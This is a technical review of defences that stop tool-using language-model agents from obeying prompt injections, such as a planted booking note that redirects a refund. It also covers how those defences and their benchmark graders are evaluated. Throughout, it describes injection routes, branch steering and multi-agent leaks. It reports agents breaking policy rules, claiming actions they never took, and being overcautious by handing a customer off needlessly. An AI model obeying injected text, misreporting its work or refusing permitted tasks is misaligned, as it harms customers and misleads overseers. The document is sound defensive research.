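An injection can succeed in two ways, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). The agent makes a call that isn't in its plan, or the injection corrupts a value that the plan uses. If the agent writes its plan before it reads the record, and software holds it to that plan, only some effects of the note remain possible:

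| Effect of the note | Agent chooses each call in turn | Plan fixed before the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| an extra step, such as a second refund | possible | prevented |
| a new order, such as refunding before cancelling | possible | prevented |
| the planned refund goes to the wrong account | possible | possible, if the plan takes the account from the notes |
| the agent takes the wrong branch | possible | possible, if a guard depends on the notes |

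*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the protection in the first two rows control-flow integrity. Tool results can select a branch already in the plan, but they can't add a new one. SOTERIA's guided mode doesn't provide this, because the model reads each result and may propose calls outside the plan.

If the plan takes the refund account from the payment record, a booking note can't change it. But a customer might say, "Refund me to the account in my booking notes." *PlanGuard* (2026) gives a similar example, "Pay the bill in the email". The request shows that paying is the right action, but it gives the planner nothing to check the payee or the amount against.

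### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects both the steps and the values. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in restricted Python.
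2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs a value from free text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

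For the customer who wants the refund sent to the account in the notes, the program might contain these lines:

```
resv    = get_reservation("RES123")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should get the refund?",
                          resv.notes, AccountNumber)
# flown check, age check, cancellation and read-back
refund("RES123", resv.amount_paid, account)
```

The interpreter could tag the values like this:

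| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"RES123"` | the customer's request | customer, airline |
| `resv.amount_paid` | the payment system | customer, airline |
| `resv.notes` | text that an agency can edit | customer, airline, agency |
| `account` | the notes, through the quarantined model | customer, airline, agency |

The quarantined model reads the malicious note and may well obey it. All it can do, though, is return an account number, and the tag on that number still lists the notes as a source. The policy for `refund` then tests the tag:

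```
def refund_policy(rid, amount, account):
    if is_trusted(account):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The account comes from text that others can edit.")
```

The interpreter denies the refund. It would also deny the refund if the note were genuine, because the policy checks only where the account came from and cannot check whether it is correct.

The reader tags protect private data. Suppose the plan also emails the agency a summary of the record, and the summary includes the customer's passport number. Only the customer and the airline may read that number, so a policy can block the email.

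### Completed tasks and cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Attackers' instructions appear in the data that the tools return. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%. Later tests by other researchers found lower rates. The most detailed comes from *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system and ran CaMeL with the policies its authors had written for AgentDojo:

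| | GPT-4.1, no defence | GPT-4.1, CaMeL | Sonnet 4.5, no defence | Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 82.5% | 42.3% | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 56.9% | 46.4% | 86.8% | 50.8% |
| Successful attacks | 34.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cost per run | $0.012 | $0.034 | $0.053 | $0.076 |

CaMeL roughly halved the number of completed tasks without attacks. With GPT-4.1, the gap in task completion shrank to about 10 percentage points under attack, because injections also derailed the undefended agent. With Sonnet 4.5, no attack succeeded against the undefended agent, so CaMeL lowered task completion by 40 points with no measurable gain in security. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 is safe without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found no successful attacks on GPT-5.5, but they warn against treating that result as evidence of general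 robustness, because attacks adapted to each model got past every frontier model tested in a large study.

*SecureClaw* (2026) also found that none of 629 attempted attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. In a test by Nikolaou and colleagues, it completed 49 with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median task.

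Differences in setup probably explain some of the spread. For example, the privileged model has to write code that reads a tool's result before it has seen one, so CaMeL needs tool descriptions that specify the format of every result. CaMeL also reduces task success less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these losses don't include failures caused by a policy denying legitimate calls.

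### CaMeL's limits

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that CaMeL lacked formal verification, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. Tallam and Miller, who considered what a company would need before deploying it, list several other problems:

- **The request.** CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. An airline can't, because its users are the public, so R1 to R4 still have to apply to the program.
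- **The reply.** CaMeL checks tool calls but not the agent's final answer. A summary of the booking could repeat the attacker's instruction, and the customer might follow it.
- **Side channels.** The number of calls, an error or a delay can reveal private data even if every call is permitted.
- **Speed.** Two models mean more requests. By Tallam and Miller's estimate, reading ten emails could take over ten seconds.
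- **Upkeep.** Each tool needs its own policy, and a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent ones.
- **Language.** Even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions, that make programs hard to analyse.

They also object that CaMeL treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They would let the agent read public data after a basic check, require a quick confirmation before it uses untrusted values to change the user's files, and require strong approval before it makes payments or sends email. This seems sensible for the airline, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

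The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a lookup agent copies the booking notes into its instructions to a refund agent. Both agents run CaMeL, but the refund agent trusts its instructions, so its privileged model reads the malicious note directly. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, averaged over five models. No attacks succeeded when agents had to send values from tools through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model couldn't see.

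### CaMeLoT: checking the program before it runs

In the RES123 program, the policy denies the refund only after the agent has cancelled the reservation. The customer then has neither a flight nor a refund. CaMeL also tests each call separately, so it has no natural way to express R4, which requires a later call.

CaMeLoT addresses both problems by checking the program before any tool runs. Software converts the program into a state machine and labels each state with the tool called there, the tools called earlier and whether each argument is tainted. An argument is tainted if it comes from the quarantined model or an untrusted tool, or is calculated using such a value.

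A model checker, nuXmv, then tests rules in computation tree logic (CTL). CTL has the same G, F, X and U operators as LTL, but each comes with A, for "on every path", or E, for "on some path":

```
R1, order only:   AG (cancel → check_no_flown_called)
R4:               AG (cancel → AF get_reservation)
Refund account:   AG (refund → account_trusted)
Goal:             EF refund
```

The last rule requires at least one path that reaches a refund, so it rejects a program that always refuses the customer, even though R1 to R4 allow it.

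If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses a description of that path to rewrite the program. Here the path would show `refund` receiving an account from the quarantined model. The privileged model could take the account from the payment record instead, and RES123 would still be active.

Like AgentProof, CaMeLoT ignores guards, so it can't check the result of `check_no_flown` or the 24-hour limit. It also treats a value as tainted if its trustworthiness depends on facts known only at runtime. If `get_reservation` returns the payment details and the notes together, CaMeLoT may treat both as tainted and reject a safe program. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards and cover the reader tags, which CaMeLoT mostly ignores.

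In the first of three experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's AgentDojo policies in CTL, covering 22 of the 28. They then ran both systems on the 97 tasks without attacks. In 22 tasks, the model's program failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, and both blocked the program in 17 of those 59. The researchers had turned off repairs for policy violations, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 17 the model could have fixed.

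The second experiment used an agent that investigates security alerts. The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe versions, each of which broke a different rule, such as leaving an incident ticket open. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a model had written, and CaMeL caught none of them.

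In the third experiment, a model read the user's request and extracted what the plan had to do. It filled in templates such as "after a, b must eventually happen", which ordinary code turned into CTL. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model identified exactly the right set of data-changing tools. In hand-made tests, the extracted rules blocked 20 faulty plans and accepted 20 correct ones. These rules provide part of the goal test that other plan checkers lack, although a wrong extraction would go unnoticed. The templates mattered most for weak models. When models wrote CTL directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid formulas for only 12 of the 97 tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 96.

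### Tasks that depend on unread data

The main objection to all this is that an agent often can't know what to do until it has read the data. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the request leaves open, and finds that defences do worse as it leaves more open. Airline requests could fall into its three categories like this:

| Category | Request | What the agent can fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
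| Fully specified | "Cancel RES123 and refund my card." | the steps and where each value comes from |
| Parameter open | "Refund the amount in my letter." | the steps, but not the amount |
| Action open | "Do what my letter asks." | only reading the letter |

Two groups give different counts of the AgentDojo tasks that depend on data the agent has not yet read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls and final answer works for all possible data. By their count, this describes 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks, or 20 of the 97 in total. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six tasks that need planning during the run.

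The definitions may account for much of the difference. Cancelling RES123 is data-dependent by the first definition, because the right calls depend on the booking's age, yet one program with a guard covers both cases. By these counts, 79% to 94% of AgentDojo tasks allow a fixed plan. Nobody has a comparable figure for real work, which Li and colleagues argue involves far more open-ended tasks.

CaMeL completes few such tasks. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, all of which require planning during the run, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested. Li and colleagues had instructed the agents in these tests not to ask the user for confirmation. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which let untrusted content determine part of the plan. CaMeL completed 7.4% of the benchmark with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

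But data-dependent tasks can't explain all of CaMeL's losses. In the AgentDojo test with GPT-4.1, it completed 39 fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Only 20 tasks are data-dependent, so at least 19 of the lost tasks had another cause. Policy denials and extraction failures may explain them. In the ReplanInject results, a policy denied a call unrelated to the attack in 574 of 1,215 runs, and the quarantined model failed to extract a value in another 377.

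Less strict policies can recover some of the tasks that stricter ones block. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compared two policies on AgentDojo, both combined with the benchmark's built-in defence. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under a policy that banned consequential calls once the agent had read anything untrusted, and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from.

### Writing the branches in advance

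One reply to the objection is that a planner can often foresee what the data might contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tests this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen. It writes one large program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a pop-up covering the page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. About half of each program never ran.

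The researchers report that the agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This means that, of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the protected agent solved 57% in at least one of five attempts. It solved 28% at the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure for an agent that issues refunds. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

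Misleading content on the screen can still push the agent into the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their extra checks did not reliably prevent it. An airline can limit the damage by making guards depend on structured fields, such as the booking time, and never on the notes.

### Replanning from limited answers

A second option is to let the planner receive a small amount of information from the data. In FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, the planner can send an isolated model a question that has only a few possible answers, then use the answer to choose its next step. For a customer's letter, the question could be whether the customer wants a refund, a new flight, a different seat or none of these. An attacker who controls the letter can cause a wrong answer, but can't pass an instruction to the planner.

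Trident also measures this influence in bits. A question with *k* possible answers counts as log₂ *k* bits, so the question about the letter counts as 2. Feedback that could depend on hidden data, such as whether a call succeeded, counts as 1 bit. If the administrator allows β bits for answers and σ for feedback, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action.

With no limit set, the median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million courses of action, so the bound guarantees little for a typical run. The researchers attribute Trident's results to its other protections, which are policies, user approval and hiding raw text from the planner. Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject tasks, while CaMeL completed 9% to 10%. When the content decided which actions to take,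 Trident's completion rate fell to between 22% and 41%.

Other systems let the planner read everything. In *ActGuard* (2026), before the agent sees the latest result, it predicts which tools it might need next, and an audit compares its next call with that prediction. *SecPO* (2026) trains the model to resist injections. The trained model completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, as many as the undefended version, while CaMeL completed none. However, SecPO's protection depends on the model continuing to recognise attacks.

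### Asking the user

When a policy would deny a call, the software can prompt the user to approve it instead. On ReplanInject under attack, FIDES's task completion rose from 5.1% to 36.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 3.3% to 75.2% with Sonnet 4.5 once users could approve calls.

Trident made about one approval request per attacked run. When the researchers approved every request automatically, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded when the researchers assumed that the user would reject every request showing the attacker's call. Success rates with real users will fall somewhere in between. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests showed an attacker's call, so a user would see at least ten harmless requests for each dangerous one and might stop reading them. Tallam and Miller therefore want confirmations only for riskier actions.

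Approval helps least with tasks such as "Do what my letter asks", where the attacker's instruction can look just like the customer's own. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, 14% to 28% of attacks succeeded when every request was approved automatically.

A request for approval also has to show the user what is suspicious. The customer with RES123 would say yes to "Approve refund of 240 dollars?" It would be better for the agent to tell the customer that the money would go to an account from the booking notes, which a travel agency edited yesterday, and offer to refund the original card instead.

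## Measuring whether structured plans make agents safer

Measuring whether plan checking and a monitor have made an airline's agent safer takes more than one number, because an agent can obey R1 to R4 by refusing every request, or complete many tasks by granting every one.

### Four measures

For each run i, let Sᵢ be 1 if the task ended in the correct state and 0 otherwise. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one constraint and 0 otherwise. Sah and colleagues define success, safe success and unsafe success over n runs as below, and He and colleagues also report conformance:

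```
success rate        = (1/n) Σ Sᵢ
conformance         = (1/n) Σ (1 − Vᵢ)
safe success rate   = (1/n) Σ Sᵢ (1 − Vᵢ)
unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate
```

He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks with the policy in its prompt and no other safeguard. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | No rule broken | Rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 17 | 7 | 24 |
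| Task not completed | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

The success rate is 24/50 (48%) and conformance is 32/50 (64%). Safe success is 17/50 (34%) and unsafe success is 7/50 (14%), so 29% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Software has to count safe successes run by run, because multiplying 48% by 64% would give 31% instead of 34%. A task lowers conformance by the same amount whether it has one violation or five. The 18 tasks in the "rule broken" column contained 29 violations.

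Many evaluations, including ToolGate's, report only part of this.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) also requires evidence. A run scores 1 only if the agent reached the goal, took a permitted route and left proof of the result. In one example, a code repair passes every test and touches no protected file, but scores 0 because the agent never ran the tests on the version it submitted. For RES123, the read-back that R4 requires would be the proof.

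### Why the final state is not enough

GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of two reservations and cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. It received full marks because the final database matched the expected one.

Looking up whether the customer has flown doesn't change the database, so comparing final states can expose a skipped check only when the customer has flown and the agent should have refused. Here the agent skipped the check but happened to be right, so it gets the same grade as an agent that checked.

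The upgrade is harder to explain because it does change the record. If the comparison covers cabin class, the expected database must also contain the upgrade, which would mean the benchmark's designers accepted a workaround that He and colleagues consider forbidden.

*NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents that handle digital tokens, measured how much different graders miss. Of 3,195 recorded runs, a grader that examined the final state passed 63 that a grader of the full trace rejected. In 43 of the 63, the agent had given another account forbidden approval to move tokens. Comparing the initial and final states works better, but it missed 239 of 254 planted cases in which an agent granted an approval and then revoked it.

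The gap can be much larger in customer service. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task. They counted a success only if it also passed six checks on the agent's actions and statements:

| Model | Tasks | Success | Success after six checks | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
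| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but fewer when runs also had to pass the checks. The checks also revealed unreliable behaviour in GPT-5, which completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the checks.

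These figures are high partly because three of the six checks concern what the agent told the customer. An agent fails if it misquotes the policy, invents a price or claims to have done something it hasn't. Actions that broke the policy accounted for only 24% to 35% of the errors in the airline runs the researchers reviewed by hand. A monitor that reads only tool calls would miss most of the other errors, even if it reported 100% conformance.

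GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Human reviewers confirmed 94% to 95% of the 131 airline runs it flagged, but their review doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

### SOTERIA's results

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, where agents work with files, documents and command-line tools. Four models each attempted every task once with each method, using low reasoning effort where the model had that setting.

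SOTERIA had four competitors:

- **No guardrail** gives the model the tools and the written policy.
- **NeMo Guardrails** has the agent's own model judge each call.
- **AgentSpec** tests calls against the researchers' constraints, which they translated into its trigger rules.
- **Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC)** tests preconditions and other conditions during the run.

The table shows safe success rates in percent.

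| Tasks | Model | No guardrail | NeMo | AgentSpec | ABC | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 35.1 |
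| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 56.1 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 29.8 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 18.6 |

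SOTERIA had the highest safe success rate in all 12 rows, and its average was 1.7 times that of the best competitor in each row. With Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, the safe success rate was 88.0% (44 tasks) with SOTERIA and 56.0% (28 tasks) with AgentSpec. Over 828 runs per method, agents committed 305 violations with no guardrail, 249 with NeMo, 223 with ABC, 212 with AgentSpec and none with SOTERIA.

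Much of SOTERIA's gain in safe completion came from completing more tasks rather than avoiding violations. Without a guardrail, Opus's completion rate on the retail tasks was 53.5%, and its safe completion rate was 46.5%. Removing every violation from its completed tasks would have raised the safe completion rate by only 7 percentage points, but SOTERIA raised it by 44.

Excessive caution seems to explain this. In one retail task, Opus made 11 lookups for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. Without a guardrail, it made the necessary change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one. With SOTERIA, it made the change every time, because the plan specified which tool to call and what arguments to use.

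Replanning at every turn made SOTERIA cost more than every other method on the airline and retail tasks. With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents with SOTERIA and 32 cents without a guardrail. Dividing by the safe success rate gives a cost per safely completed task of 90 cents with SOTERIA and 61 cents without a guardrail. On the retail tasks, SOTERIA cost less by this measure, at 71 cents compared with 80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and SOTERIA cut Opus's cost per task on them from 97 cents to 43.

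### Which components helped

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's components one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row comes from the main results.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, safe success | GPT-5.4-mini, conformance | Gemini 3 Flash, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash, conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guardrail | 34% | 64% | 28% | 58% |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
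| + plan verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| + runtime monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The monitor helped most, raising the safe success rate by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini. Verifying the plan added one safely completed task for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. Sub-plans added two for GPT-5.4-mini and three for Gemini, and also made plans much easier to verify.

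Verification may be more useful than these results show. It may matter most once a monitor starts blocking calls, but He and colleagues never ran the monitor with an unverified plan for comparison.

### Results that cut the other way

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 tasks (30.2%) without a guardrail but eight (18.6%) with SOTERIA. Safe successes still rose from five to eight, because the unguarded agent had broken a rule in eight of its 13 successes. Haiku's completed tasks also fell with SOTERIA, from seven to four, while its safe successes rose from two to four.

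Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. The most common violations on Toolathlon were writing a file without first looking at the folder and not reading the file back afterwards. Someone who wants a finished spreadsheet may prefer 13 completed tasks with some checks missing, but an airline that can't reverse a cancellation probably wouldn't.

SOTERIA's lead over AgentSpec also shrank when the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini. To save money, they allowed three planning retries instead of eight.

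| Method | Mean safe success | 95% confidence interval | Conformance | Violations per run of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA | 50.8% | 46.3% to 55.3% | 100% | 0 |
| AgentSpec | 48.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% | 91.2% | 4.4 |
| NeMo | 37.6% | 31.7% to 43.5% | 74.0% | 21.2 |
| No guardrail | 35.2% | 27.8% to 42.6% | 65.2% | 30.6 |

The intervals for SOTERIA and AgentSpec overlap, and chance could easily explain a difference of 2.8 percentage points. The 10-point lead in the main results comes from a single run with more retries. SOTERIA's advantage in conformance is much clearer, but conformance is also the measure that the study's design favours most.

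### Problems with the comparison

SOTERIA's perfect conformance is expected, because its monitor enforces the same constraints that He and colleagues used for grading. Independent grading would require rules that someone else wrote from the policy text. Separate tests can reveal failures that an agent's own checks miss. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a different paper with the same short title, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) studied agents that write their own tools. Of 222 such tools, 215 failed every test that the agents had not seen, although the checks during the agents' sessions had reported no problems.

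The constraints were also corrected during the audit of the results, and constraints that change after the runs can end up fitting those runs. Freezing the corrected constraints and using them to grade a new set of tasks would remove that doubt.

Some of the violations may be harmless. Suppose an agent reads in the reservation record that the first flight leaves next week. The customer can't have flown yet, but the agent still breaks the constraint if it cancels without calling `check_no_flown`. Another airline constraint requires the same call before the agent passes a customer to a human after looking up a reservation. An agent that looks up a reservation and immediately hands over a difficult case therefore counts as a violator, just like one that cancels a flight the customer has already taken.

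AgentSpec's violations are also puzzling, because all 24 airline constraints restrict a call based on its arguments and what came before it. A monitor that applied them fully could have blocked every violation. The translated rules were probably weaker than the originals. The study also left out Agent-C, which had reached 100% conformance in its own tests.

SOTERIA's agents also had sub-plans for the standard procedures, whereas the competing agents had only the policy text. Expert-written steps greatly improved tool calls in the *Routine* experiments, so better instructions may account for part of SOTERIA's lead. A fairer test would give every agent the same procedures in plain language.

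Finally, all four models are older than today's best. A newer model might finish more exchanges without a plan, in which case planning would help less.

### Graders that accept wrong outcomes

Even the success rates depend on a grader that can be wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official graders of several benchmarks with solutions whose correctness they already knew. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they made four kinds of solution from the reference answer:

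- the reference itself, which should pass
- a run that does nothing, which should fail
- near-misses with one step missing or one argument slightly wrong, which should fail
- harmless variations, such as an extra lookup, which should pass

The grader judged all of them correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53% of the near-misses per task. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the correct answer changes nothing in the database, so the empty run passed the database comparison, and it received full marks on 23 of them.

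The 50 airline tasks in He and colleagues' study come from the same benchmark. If they include all 24 tasks that require no database change, and those tasks are unchanged, an agent that did nothing would have a safe success rate of 46%, higher than GPT-5.4-mini's 34% without a guardrail. The flaw can't explain SOTERIA's best result, though, because Opus completed 44 of the 50 tasks, and at least 20 of those would have required a change to the database.

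Other benchmarks have similar faults. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to a reference solution with a section of code removed. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave two different verdicts on the same answer.

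Zhang and colleagues also had models write new graders, which tended to make the opposite mistake. On Terminal-Bench, the graders from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how far to trust a body of evidence. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level, to "moderate", "low" or "very low", for each of four problems found in the evidence: weak study methods, conflicting results, tests unlike real use, and too little data.

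Seven of the nine claims ended with a rating of "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. They include the Verifier Tax finding and the claim that runtime enforcement reaches 100% conformance in closed domains. The two claims rated "moderate" have little to do with plans. One is that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that models translate rules into temporal logic with over 90% correct syntax.

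The ratings are fairly generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues note that readers who prefer that standard should lower every rating by one level. None of the nine claims concerns SOTERIA, but its results would probably rate "low" or "very low" under the same criteria, because they come from one study of simulated tasks and most of the figures come from single runs.

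Better studies could raise these ratings. Dantas and colleagues ask for published code, repeated runs with confidence intervals, larger sets of tasks and independent replication in realistic systems.

### A test procedure for a deployer

An airline doesn't have to wait for that research, because it can test its own agent on a copy of its booking system:

1. **Test the grader.** Write it from the policy without looking at the monitor's constraints. It should accept a correct run and harmless variations of it, and reject an empty run and near-misses. Then freeze it.

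2. **Put faults into correct plans.** Change one detail at a time and record whether the plan checker rejects the plan. Then switch the checker off, carry out the same plans and record what the monitor does. The table below gives examples.

3. **Count false blocks.** Submit correct plans and calls that differ in harmless ways, such as a different order of lookups or a booking exactly 24 hours old. The false-block rate is the number that the software rejects divided by the number submitted.

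4. **Look for undetected violations.** Have people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor reported as clean, including the messages to the customer. If they find no violations in n runs, the true rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. Fifty clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 6%, while 300 rule out rates above 1%.

5. **Measure safe success.** Compare the agent with no safeguards, with a plan only, with a monitor only and with both. Use the same model and the same instructions, and run each version several times.

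6. **Record cost and delay.** Report the cost per safely completed task, the typical delay per turn and the longest delays.

| Fault in the RES123 plan | Plan checker | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| no `check_no_flown` | should reject it (R1) | should block the cancellation |
| `hours <= 24` changed to `hours <= 48` | should reject it (R2) | should block cancellations after 24 hours |
| refund amount typed in as 240 | should reject it (R3) | should block the refund |
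| no read-back | should reject it (R4) | can only report it at the end |
| RES456 in place of RES123 | will accept it | will allow it |

The last fault is there to try out the goal test and the customer's confirmation.

The tests also need to distinguish safety from inability to do the task. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents by pairing each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin that requires the same work. It scores an agent's safety on a risky task only if the agent completed the twin. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.0% of the twins and still caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that were scored. The airline could pair a customer whose booking is 26 hours old with one whose booking is 12 hours old. An agent that refuses both hasn't shown that it understands the 24-hour limit.

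Dantas and colleagues suggest choosing the system with the highest safe success rate among those that stay within a maximum delay and can express a minimum share of the safety rules. The delay limit could exclude a strong candidate. With Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, SOTERIA's planner took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, but more than five seconds in about a quarter of turns.
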